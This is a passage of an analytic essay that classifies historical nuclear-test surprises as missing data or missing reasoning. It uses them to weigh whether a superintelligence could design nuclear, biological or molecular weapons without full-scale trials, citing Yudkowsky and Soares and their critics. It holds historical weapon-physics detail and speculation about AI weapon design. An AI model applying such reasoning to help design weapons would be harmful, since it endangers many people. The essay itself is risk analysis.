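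If "equal basis" means matching the small explosions that the United States attributes to Russia and China, the tests would do little to improve predictions of a weapon's full yield. A very small explosion stops before the fusion fuel in a boosted weapon can burn, so it cannot check the later stages. Miller thinks that explosions as small as those in the safety experiments of the 1958–61 moratorium cost too much for what they reveal, and that subcritical experiments with good instruments are much more useful. Jill Hruby, a former head of NNSA, says low-yield tests would provide some extra information but that stewardship does not need them.

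Designers would learn more from larger tests, but those tests would compete for funding with the experiments that improve the codes. The American test programme cost $548 million in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money. That is half of NNSA's present budget for research, testing and engineering, and Miller expects that new tests would cost substantially more.

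## Whether the surprises came from missing data or missing reasoning

New explosions would help designers mainly with surprises that nobody could have worked out beforehand. To see how many past surprises were like that, we can imagine an ideal reasoner on the day before each one. It knows everything anyone knew by then, including what was in secret reports, and never misses an implication. We then ask whether it could have predicted the result or, if not, whether it could have identified which quantity to measure.

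The reasoner is limited to the theories of the time. Physicists in the 1940s had no complete theory of nuclear forces. With one, and an unlimited computer, the reasoner could calculate cross-sections instead of measuring them, and very little would count as missing data.

### Four classes of surprise

Some surprises come from a quantity that designers need but have not measured, or have measured badly. Some come from an inference that nobody drew, although it follows in a few steps from known facts. Others could be predicted from known facts, but only with a calculation too large for the computers of the day. A surprise could also come from a process nobody had conceived of, because no known fact pointed to it.

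*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives an example from geology of an unconceived process. Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. His calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

The table sorts the main surprises by cause. It lists a surprise under missing data if nobody had measured a relevant constant or thought of the process involved, and under missing reasoning if nobody had drawn the relevant inference or the calculation was too large to do. It marks a case "open" where the public evidence does not identify the cause.

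| Surprise | Class | What the reasoner could have known the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls's critical mass | Inference | That their cross-section was far too large |
| Deuterium–tritium fusion | Constant | That the reaction was worth measuring |
| Plutonium-240 | Constant | That reactors probably made it and that it might be dangerous |
| Baker's contaminated ships | Constant | That the water would be radioactive, but not how hard the ships would be to clean |
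| The classical Super's failure to burn | Calculation | That energy gains and losses were close |
| Ruth and Ray | Constant | That the equation of state was uncertain and the design was a gamble |
| Tritium from lithium-7 | Inference | That fast neutrons would produce it |
| Bravo's yield | Open | That 15 megatons was possible |
| Bravo's fallout | Inference | That the top of the cloud might drop fallout |
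| Koon | Inference | That neutrons would heat the fusion stage too early |
| Loss of yield with age | Calculation | How fast the material decayed, but not what this did to the yield |
| Starfish's radiation belt | Process | That a belt would form, but not how strong it would be |
| The pulse over Hawaii | Inference | That the pulse would be very strong |
| The W80 in the cold | Open | That nobody had exploded one at that temperature |
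| NIF's missed ignition | Calculation | That uneven implosions were a risk, but not how much energy they would cost |

By this count, eight of the 15 surprises came from missing reasoning, five came from missing data, and two are undecided. Several of the labels are debatable. NIF's physicists, for example, lacked both measurements of some flaws and the means to calculate their effects. The table leaves out cases such as India's thermonuclear device, where people still disagree about whether anything went wrong.

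### Warnings without a number

Plutonium-240 is hard to classify because physicists saw the danger coming, but the warning did not tell Los Alamos whether to cancel a weapon. The ideal reasoner could not have calculated how much of the isotope there was, which Bernstein considers the real surprise, or how often it split. Counting fissions in tiny samples worked far better. Hayes gives a rate of 920 neutrons per gram per second for plutonium-240. At about 2.2 neutrons per fission, that comes to

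920 × 3,600 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 1.5 million fissions per gram per hour

The early Los Alamos figure was 1.66 million, only about 10% higher.

The table therefore lists plutonium-240 as an unmeasured constant, even though the reasoner would have known what to measure, which is the easier half of the test. The same is true of deuterium–tritium fusion, for which a 1938 paper had suggested a large cross-section but gave no usable value.

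Starfish is the only case listed as an unconceived process, and that classification is doubtful. Physicists had made weaker radiation belts before, so they could expect another, but they seem not to have imagined the jets of debris that probably filled this one. Those jets obeyed known laws of physics, so a reasoner with a large enough computer might have predicted them. If so, Starfish should be listed with the calculations instead. None of the 15 cases clearly resembles Kelvin's, in which a whole branch of physics was still unknown.

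### Inferences that somebody could have drawn

The step that Frisch and Peierls missed in 1940 was very short. Merle Tuve, of the Carnegie Institution, had measured the fission cross-section of natural uranium as 3 millibarns for neutrons of 0.6 million electronvolts. Bohr and Wheeler had predicted that neutrons of this energy would not split uranium-238, so the fissions had to come from the rare uranium-235. Chadwick scales the result up by 129 to allow for that rarity:

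3 millibarns × 129 ≈ 0.4 barns

Frisch and Peierls used a fission cross-section of 10 barns for uranium-235, although Tuve's measurement had appeared in Bohr and Wheeler's paper. James Chadwick still remembered the page number three decades later.

Predicting lithium-7's behavior took slightly more reasoning. Bates and Chadwick argue that by 1954 physicists "should have expected" it to produce tritium, in effect because they already had the two pieces of information they needed. A fast neutron can bounce off a lithium-7 nucleus and leave it in an excited state. A 1952 survey of the energy levels of light nuclei contained enough information about how such states decay to show that some would break up into tritium and helium.

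This argument shows that the reaction happens, but not how often. Thomas's July 1954 report quoted a measured cross-section of 410 millibarns for all collisions that leave lithium-7 excited or broken up, which set a rough upper limit on how much tritium the reaction could produce. Someone reasoning without that number would at least have known to ask for it.

Modern calculations found that lithium-7 contributed little to Bravo's yield, so the yield has to be classified separately from the lithium-7 surprise. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the designers used a poor equation of state, in which case the cause may have been an unmeasured constant. Another possibility is that the calculation was too large for the designers' computers and they had to simplify it too much. Better reasoning would have helped with an oversized calculation, but perhaps not with an unmeasured constant. The best-known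 wrong prediction in weapon design is therefore not yet evidence for either missing data or missing reasoning.

Attributing Koon's failure to missing reasoning depends on the published diagnosis being right. Designers knew that fission releases neutrons and that neutrons heat what they hit. Livermore's computers might not have been able to calculate how much the neutrons would heat the fusion stage, but the published account calls the mistake a simple design defect, which makes it more likely that the designers overlooked an inference.

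The best evidence about the pulse over Hawaii is Longmire's view that physicists already had the facts they needed. However, by the time he found the explanation, he knew the existing theory had failed, which the ideal reasoner would not have known.

It is unclear whether the W80 failure came from missing data or missing reasoning, because the weapon's designers could not reproduce it even years later. They may have lacked data on a property of some cold material, or a good enough computer code.

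### Errors in measured constants

A missing measurement is easier to spot than an error shared by every existing measurement. The most striking example from Capote and colleagues is the fission cross-section of uranium-235, perhaps the most important number in the field. They compare measurements from 1940 to the mid-1980s, for neutrons between 0.02 and 1 million electronvolts. The earliest values were much too high, and those from the early 1960s still look abnormally high. The likely reason is that some neutrons bounced off the surroundings and slowed down before reaching the sample. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so an experimenter who underestimated their number would get too large a cross-section. Capote and colleagues do not know whether this explains the whole error, and they think it more practical to reject the oldest results than to correct them.

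Better equipment can also introduce new errors. Physicists measuring how boron-10 reacts with neutrons adopted a more sophisticated detector to separate the two particles the reaction produces. When both particles flew off in nearly the same direction, the analysis rejected the event as a false signal. This made the measured cross-sections too low until somebody noticed the error.

Measurements of a whole system, which are meant to catch mistakes like these, have unrecognised errors of their own. Capote and colleagues compared the calculated and measured multiplication factor *k* for five experiments with bare spheres of highly enriched uranium, which are among the simplest critical assemblies. The differences varied by about 0.45% from sphere to sphere, although the experimenters had typically claimed an accuracy of about 0.1%. Switching between three sets of nuclear data hardly changed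 the pattern, so the variation came from errors in the experiments or their descriptions rather than in the cross-sections.

Sometimes careful reading is enough to find the fault. The listed dimensions and density of another assembly, a French cylinder called Caliban, implied a mass 0.5% higher than the documented one. This difference accounted for nearly half of an unusually large disagreement. But many of the old assemblies no longer exist, so physicists cannot measure them again.

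These examples might be unusual, so it helps to know how often published measurements are badly wrong. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. For two measurements *x*₁ and *x*₂ of the same quantity, with stated uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, he calculated

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

If the uncertainties were right and the errors followed the usual bell curve, *z* would exceed 5 in about six of every ten million comparisons. In nuclear physics it exceeded 5 in 3.3% of comparisons, nearly 60,000 times as often. The rate was higher, at 6.2%, when national laboratories compared important measurement standards.

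Bailey blames large disagreements on mistakes and unknown unknowns. Physicists at LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, measured a particle's mass for several years without realising that nearby electric trains were disturbing the collider's magnets.

Bailey also found that errors become less common as they get larger, but much more slowly than the bell curve implies. Under the bell curve, 0.27% of comparisons should show a gap of more than three stated uncertainties, but in nuclear physics he found 8.2%. A reasoner could not tell from this pattern which constants were wrong, but it could estimate how many were and leave more margin. The 8.2% figure is only a rough guide for weapons, because his nuclear data came from a table of radioactive isotopes and he compared measurements with each other instead of with the true value.

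Agreement between experiments can also be misleading. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a study in which Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found that physicists had understated their uncertainties for nearly every fundamental constant in the study. The exception was a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which should equal one if everybody has calibrated their equipment properly. Those results had only a 1 in 200 chance of clustering so tightly around one. The experimenters knew the ratio should be one and had apparently steered their results towards it.

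### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg deal with errors anywhere in an argument, including its constants. Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

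Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the report is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's own estimate, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also discuss a safety argument for a particle collider that used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about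 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction.

Legal scholars have also discussed this point. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number by itself.

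One objection is that a flaw could just as easily make the true risk lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but an estimate already close to zero has hardly any room to fall. Another objection is that the problem can never go away because every argument might be flawed. They reply that several independent arguments are much less likely to fail together. Even if there were a 90% chance that their own paper was wrong, they add, the one in a billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

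Very high probabilities have the same problem in reverse, which is the form that matters to a weapon designer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer calculates a 99.9% chance that a new device will work. There is a 5% chance of a serious flaw in the calculation, and a flawed design works half the time. The real chance of success is

0.999 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 97.4%

The chance of failure is about 26 times what the designer calculated, and further improvements to the calculated 99.9% would barely reduce it.

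Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into bad theories, bad models and bad calculations, and Castle Bravo is their main example of a bad model. They say the designers understood the theory but left out lithium-7, which supplied most of the explosion's energy. That diagnosis is mistaken if Bates and Chadwick are correct.

The formula still holds, because it follows from the rules of probability and doesn't depend on any example. Bravo also remains a case of experts in a hard science making a serious error when they knew the stakes were high. Even the label might still apply, since Ord and colleagues count wrong parameters as part of the model, and that would include a wrong equation of state. But Bravo would no longer support the specific lesson that the designers should have looked harder for missing reactions.

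Koon would illustrate the formula better than Bravo. The formula matters most when an argument makes an outcome look almost impossible. Koon's yield fell well below the lowest its designers had predicted, whereas Los Alamos had calculated before the Bravo test that a yield of about 15 megatons was possible.

The lithium story may be an even better example. Specialists at the laboratory that built Bravo believed an apparently mistaken explanation for decades, with little documentation to support it. The 2024 calculation could also be flawed, but Livermore's check makes that less likely. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of independent replication.

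### Hindsight and famous failures

Once a surprise has been explained, it is easy to say what the designers should have noticed. Bates and Chadwick wrote 70 years after Bravo and knew which reaction to look up. In February 1954 the people preparing the test had many other possibilities to consider, including the weather officer's suggestion that a large explosion might set off a typhoon. That suggestion has been forgotten, but Seaborg's warning about plutonium-240 looks wise today because it came true.

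A fairer test would use only what people wrote before each surprise, and would also count the warnings that proved wrong. By that test, the evidence of missing reasoning is good for plutonium-240. It is also good for Bravo's fallout, because a scientist had reported possible fallout from the top of Mike's cloud. The evidence is weaker for lithium-7, Koon and the pulse over Hawaii, where the claim that someone could have predicted the result depends mostly on later explanations. Without those three, the table would have only five clear cases of missing reasoning.

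In hindsight, people can also blame a surprise on the wrong cause. Every model leaves something out, so people who search for an omission will nearly always find one. Los Alamos correctly found that it had treated lithium-7 crudely, but it seems to have stopped looking for other causes too soon.

The choice of cases is another problem, because the 15 in the table are mostly ones that somebody found interesting enough to write about. The proportions in each class may be quite different for surprises in general. Bravo is famous mainly because its fallout harmed people. Romeo exceeded its prediction by a larger factor less than four weeks later, but far fewer people have heard of it. Chadwick says that the Trinity device "overperformed" too, but histories usually treat Trinity as a triumph.

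This selection probably makes full-scale tests look more necessary than they were. During the war, new measurements caused what Chadwick calls "drastic swings" in the estimated critical masses. Few people remember those surprises, because scientists caught them before anyone had built a bomb. Secrecy could bias the record the other way by hiding failures that nobody ever explained.

Historians with access to the secret files could reduce both biases. They could pick old tests at random, including successful ones, and give the documents from before each test to physicists who do not know the result. If those physicists predicted the surprises more often than the original designers did, without also predicting many that never happened, that would be good evidence that the surprises came from missing reasoning.

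## Whether a superintelligence could design weapons without full-scale trials

People who argue about what a superintelligence could do without trials rely mostly on famous examples, because nobody has yet asked physicists to predict the results of a random sample of old tests. Many of these people are thinking about molecular machines rather than bombs, but they cite the Manhattan Project and Castle Bravo as evidence. They disagree mainly about how far better thinking can replace experiments.

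### How thinking can replace an experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that a superintelligence would kill everyone. In its online supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that even a superintelligence would sometimes have to wait for results. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip in which the shopper spends two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to

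2 ÷ 10 + 1 = 1.2 hours

and no car can shorten it to less than an hour. Faster thinking is like the car, and experiments are like the hour in the shop. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better thinker can shorten that hour too, because it needs fewer experiments and can design better ones. They suggest several ways to do this, and some fit the history of nuclear weapons better than others.

Existing observations are sometimes enough to answer a question without a new test. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not, so Yudkowsky and Soares think careful people could have accepted it before the eclipse observations of 1919. Lithium-7 is a nuclear example, because Thomas used mostly existing measurements to work out how readily it makes tritium. Plutonium-240 is a counterexample. Its rate of spontaneous fission could not be inferred from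 older data, and the best formula of the time was wrong by a factor of about two million for the neighbouring isotope.

A clever reasoner might also find a faster test that is just as reliable. The history of nuclear weapons supports this suggestion best, since Segrè's group ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb by testing a speck of plutonium in a log cabin.

Yudkowsky and Soares also propose running many quick, less reliable tests in parallel. This works for random errors but not for an error that all the tests share. If each of *n* measurements has a random error of typical size *s*, and all of them share an unrecognised error *δ*, the typical error of their average is

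√(*s*²/*n* + *δ*²)

If the random error *s* is 10% and the shared error *δ* is 5%, a single measurement is typically off by about 11%. Averaging a hundred measurements reduces this to 5.1%, and averaging a million would still leave 5%. The early measurements of uranium-235's fission cross-section had a shared error of this kind. A superintelligence might well think of a different experiment that avoids the error, but it would still have to do the experiment.

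Another suggestion is to run several complicated tests at once and rely on a superintelligence to separate the results. India did something like this in 1998, when it exploded three devices together, so their seismic signals mixed. Better analysis might get more out of the recordings, but it can't recover information that no instrument captured.

### What the first bomb makers could predict

Yudkowsky wrote in a social media post that the makers of the first nuclear weapons had precisely predicted, by analysis, both the outcome and each step towards it. He was arguing that AI developers understand their systems far less well. His description fits Little Boy better than the implosion bomb. According to *Weapons Radiochemistry Trinity and Beyond*, planning for the Trinity test began in March 1944, and more and more scientists thought a test was necessary because they had great difficulty predicting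 how the implosion weapon would perform. Sixteen months later, their bets on its yield still ranged from zero to 45 kilotons.

The first nuclear reactor is a better example of precise prediction. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another part of the book's supplement, describes how Enrico Fermi started it under a university sports stand on 2 December 1942. Before an assistant pulled a control rod out by another 12 inches, Fermi announced that the radioactivity would now climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is an increase of

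2^(28/2) = 2¹⁴ ≈ 16,000 times

Fermi had set the multiplication factor *k* at 1.0006. He knew beforehand that raising it by about another 0.65% would make the reaction grow far too fast for anyone to stop, so he kept *k* below that level.

But about four years earlier, Fermi had thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, with a chance of around 10%. *Failures in technology forecasting* argues that most of the information he needed was not available then. By 1942 physicists had measured how many neutrons fission releases and had built smaller piles of uranium and graphite. This work gave Fermi better data, though his reasoning had not improved much.

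Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that understanding is always enough. They point out that Fermi could have been wrong, and that an unknown process appearing only at higher power might have caused a disaster in Chicago. Their example, lithium-7 in Castle Bravo, now looks like a poor choice, but the possibility doesn't depend on it.

Boaz Barak makes a different objection to Yudkowsky's use of the Manhattan Project. In *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, he writes that the project did not succeed by intelligence alone and that the scientists were only one component of it. The plutonium timetable supports this. If a superintelligence had given Los Alamos a perfect plutonium bomb design in April 1943, the laboratory would still have waited until February 1945 for the first plutonium from Hanford.

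### Simulation and technologies nobody has built

Sokolsky (2022) argues in *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, that a truly new technology takes decades of trial and error, however clever its inventor. The examples include 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass-produced aircraft, and 40 years from Einstein's paper on relativity to Hiroshima. Faster projects, such as an American jet fighter designed and built in 143 days in the 1940s, drew on decades of earlier work. Sokolsky expects that even a very intelligent machine would need about 30 years to stop depending on human labour.

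The bomb is a weak example of this. Physicists discovered fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima, and they carried out one full-scale test in that time. A commenter under Sokolsky's post argues more generally that the time should be counted from when people begin working seriously on a problem. Still, those seven years included many smaller experiments, and the first thermonuclear device, which succeeded less than two years after its design was proposed, relied on years of work with fission bombs. Sokolsky's distinction between new technologies and extensions of old ones is sound, even if 30 years is too long.

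*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) compares designing molecular machines with designing circuit boards. An experienced engineer can design a complicated board that works the first time because other people have already studied every chip on it. Nobody has studied the parts of a new kind of molecular machine this way, so even a superintelligence would have to measure them.

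In the first comment below the post, Yudkowsky replies that the same style of argument would have failed in 2008, when people told him that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system far short of superintelligence, later did it well enough to surprise many doubters. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what no reasoner can work out. But AlphaFold learned from a large database of protein shapes that scientists had already measured. The nearest equivalent for nuclear weapons is the archive of American tests, which is mostly secret.

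A more technical objection is that exact simulation is impossibly expensive. If a computer divides each dimension of space into *K* points, the full quantum description of *N* electrons takes about

*K*^(3*N*)

numbers. With ten points per dimension and only 28 electrons, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A commenter under Ruthenis (2023), in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, concludes that it is cheaper to build something and let the universe do the calculation.

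The objection holds for exact calculations, but designers rarely need them. Commenters on the nanobots post point out that approximate methods predict many molecular properties fairly well with a tiny fraction of the computation. Weapon codes also use approximations, and the physicists who asked whether Trinity would ignite the atmosphere needed only an upper limit. Although a superintelligence could not simulate a bomb electron by electron, it might still be able to predict whether the bomb would work.

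### Practical experience and small measurements

Ruthenis argues that practical experience is useful only because it reveals how a part of the world works. Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see, without playing a game, that the centre is a good first move. A reasoner that can learn the rules in some other way doesn't need the practice.

Several commenters objected that engineers don't start out knowing the rules. Ruthenis answered that people could learn the relevant physics from small experiments, some of which need not involve rockets, and then build a rocket that worked the first time, without prototypes. Engineers don't usually work this way because it costs too much.

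Another commenter, who disagreed with Ruthenis, gave perhaps the clearest example of the middle ground, a worn pinball table. Nobody could become an expert on the table from a photograph, because it wouldn't show the dents. But a good reasoner could film the ball rolling over every part of the table and work out the rest, without playing thousands of games.

Much of the early work at Los Alamos consisted of small-scale experiments. Laboratory measurements exposed, or could have exposed, at least five of the 15 surprises in the earlier table without a nuclear explosion: the critical mass of uranium-235, the ease of deuterium–tritium fusion, plutonium-240, the production of tritium from lithium-7, and the contamination of the ships at Bikini.

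The W80 warhead is the hardest case for Ruthenis's argument, because it failed in the cold although non-nuclear experiments had found nothing wrong. A small experiment reveals only what happens under the conditions it reproduces, and some conditions inside a nuclear weapon exist almost nowhere else on Earth. Laser fusion reproduces a few of them, but extrapolating from smaller lasers was also unreliable, as the missed ignition forecast shows.

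A superintelligence might have noticed a clue in the W80 data that everyone else missed. Nobody can rule this out while the cause of the failure is secret or unknown. But it would be odd to assume that every such failure left a clue.

### Margins, fallbacks and shared errors

A designer can also allow for what they don't know. A commenter on the nanobots post quotes a passage from *Radical Abundance* in which the engineer Eric Drexler notes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel from the laws of physics. Engineers look it up or pull on a sample until it breaks, and then make a bridge stronger than it needs to be.

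A nuclear weapon can benefit from the same approach, because it usually only has to work well enough. Mike's designers could tolerate large errors in a device that weighed about 82 tons. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that engineers release unfinished software because they can fix it cheaply, but take great care over space probes because they can't. Livermore's designers likewise became more careful after their early fizzles, when another failure might have closed the laboratory.

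How much reliability is enough depends on the cost of failure. Suppose that a device works with probability *p*, that a failure in use would cost *L*, and that a full-scale test costs *C* and would reveal any fault in time to fix it. The test is worth its cost if

(1 − *p*)*L* > *C*

If *p*, the chance that the untested weapon works, is 97%, the designer should test if a failure would be 100 times as bad as having to run a test, but not if it would be only ten times as bad. Bainbridge's reasons for the Trinity test involved how bad a failure would be (*L*) as well as *p*, since he feared what a dud would give away.

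The boldest suggestion from Yudkowsky and Soares is to take the ten most likely theories and build something that works whichever is true. This answers a common worry that small uncertainties add up in a complicated plan. If a device depends on 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the chance that they all work is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If every step has an equally reliable backup that fails independently, the chance rises to

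(1 − 0.05²)²⁰ ≈ 95%

Backup designs offer little protection if they share a mistake, as the Castle series shows. Bravo, Romeo, Union and Yankee were different devices, but all four had yields above their expected ranges. If each had had an independent 10% chance of this, it would have happened to all four only once in 10,000 such series. The designers had probably made a mistake that affected every device, and four backups with the same mistake would not have protected them from it. Britain had a better kind of backup in 1957, Orange Herald, a large fission bomb that did not need the two-stage design to work.

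Backups also cover only the possibilities that somebody has listed. Koon's designers had apparently not thought of the early neutron heating that spoiled it.

An effect that nobody has thought of can raise the yield as well as lower it. Among the early tests, six of the eight or nine bad misses were too low. All seven disappointing results in weapons built for service were also too low, although a high yield would rarely be called disappointing. Low yields are probably more common because designers try to make a device work well, and an unplanned change is more likely to harm the design than improve it. An unexpectedly high yield can still be a failure for someone who needs to limit the fallout or spare nearby forces, though not for someone who only wants a large explosion.

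### Bravo as a warning about nature

In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) uses Bravo to make a different argument. He gives the standard lithium-7 account and calls the test a case in which outstanding scientists missed "a deadly possibility latent in nature". He is glad they were wrong about the lithium and not about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He worries that a superintelligence would speed up science and so uncover dangerous possibilities faster than society could learn to defend against them.

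*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025) had already set out the general argument, which builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis that some technology may be cheap, easy to make and capable of devastating civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". He thinks the danger exists even if every AI obeys its users, because some users will want destructive power. His argument does not depend on anyone being able to design a weapon without testing it.

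Bravo is a weak example of unsuspected power. Los Alamos had calculated that about 15 megatons was possible, and if Bates and Chadwick are right, lithium-7 added little to the explosion. The error was in predicting how much energy a known kind of weapon would release. None of the 15 surprises in the table clearly came from unknown physics.

The discovery of fission fits Nielsen's argument much better. Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium nuclei since 1934 without realising it. For four years, physicists had neutrons and uranium but did not know that together these could release enormous energy. Nobody was looking for a weapon. A superintelligence might have discovered fission sooner by reasoning from the existing data, which is not reassuring.

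### AI and experiments in 2026

Skill at mathematics would not be enough for an AI to design weapons without trials, because yield predictions depend on measured constants and no proof can show that a measurement is right. Mathematics itself needs no experiments, since a proof depends only on its assumptions and a computer can check every step.

AI research is a closer comparison, because it does need experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose those experiments. Each model was given eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model described the experiments it wanted, a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best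 human attempt on each task.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, so it could reach in about 17 hours of computing a score that took the expert 40. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its low end is above the human level. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring the computing they used, had doubled only about every 15 months.

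This supports the claim that better reasoners need fewer experiments, but it is much weaker evidence that they could need none. The models could run an experiment, look at the result and try again, which a designer without trials can't do. The quality of their first attempts would be a more relevant measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check.

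AI has done worse on harder questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgment among the agents' current limitations. If that was the cause, the failures don't show that a better reasoner would need more data. Agents may also make poor use of the data they get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark, built on a complex board game, that suggests AI struggles to learn from experience.

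A designer without trials would also have to notice when its simulations were wrong, and some evidence suggests that the best AI models can do this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a 2026 study in which researchers deliberately broke a simulator in various ways. Only a couple of leading models checked where it was still accurate and adjusted their estimates. Anyone who relies on weapon codes should do the same, but they would need something to check the codes against.

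How much all this matters for weapons depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists call substitutability. Let *T* be the amount of thinking and *E* the amount of experimenting, both set to 1 today. A simple formula for progress is

*P* = (½*T*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

If *ρ* is −1, unlimited thinking can at most double *P* unless *E* also rises, and there is no progress without experiments. If *ρ* is ½, 10,000 times as much thinking raises *P* about 2,500-fold, and removing the experiments hardly changes that result. People who disagree about superintelligence often assume different values of *ρ* without saying so.

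*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that thinking can replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields would suggest. If so, results like TasteVal's may overstate what better thinking can achieve elsewhere. Normal Tech lists the need for data from real-world experiments among the things that could still slow AI progress. Nobody has measured *ρ* for weapon design. It probably varies between parts of the problem, since Yu Min's group found the idea behind China's hydrogen bomb largely by calculation, but Segrè could learn how often plutonium-240 splits only by measuring it.

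### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Designing a nuclear weapon is easier today than the old surprises suggest. Frisch and Peierls did not know the fission cross-section of uranium-235 to within a factor of eight, but it is now in public databases. A superintelligence would start with much better constants and far more computing power than anyone had in 1945. Designing a simple fission weapon without a full-scale test might not even require superintelligence, because Los Alamos did this with Little Boy.

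In another respect, the record makes the task look too easy. The designers worked with engineers and factory workers who knew things that nobody wrote down, so a superintelligence could not learn those things by reading every document. It would also need to obtain fissile material, which Nielsen considers the main obstacle to building a bomb. That obstacle is unrelated to prediction, and a different kind of weapon might not have it.

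Nuclear weapons are also unusually suited to calculation. The explosion is over in about a millionth of a second, it follows well-understood physical laws, and nobody can interfere with it once it has begun. Designers can often make up for an error by adding weight. The surprises outside the bomb, such as Bravo's fallout and the Starfish radiation belt, are probably a better guide to weapons that act through a large and poorly measured environment.

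The effects of a biological weapon would be especially hard to predict without a full-scale trial, because they would depend on living bodies, which vary, and on how people and governments responded. No laboratory experiment reproduces a whole population, and there may be no equivalent of making a bomb heavier so that it works more reliably. Little Boy's success without a full-scale test is therefore very weak evidence that a biological weapon would work as predicted the first time. However, even a weapon that behaved quite differently from its designer's prediction could kill a great many people.

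The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in the opposite direction for software. Running a program costs almost nothing, and a test can be nearly identical to real use, so a designer would lose little if full-scale trials were ruled out. Molecular machines of the kind that Yudkowsky and his critics argue about have no test record, because nobody has built one. Nobody knows whether their surprises would turn up in a small experiment, as plutonium-240 did, or only in the finished machine, as the W80's did.
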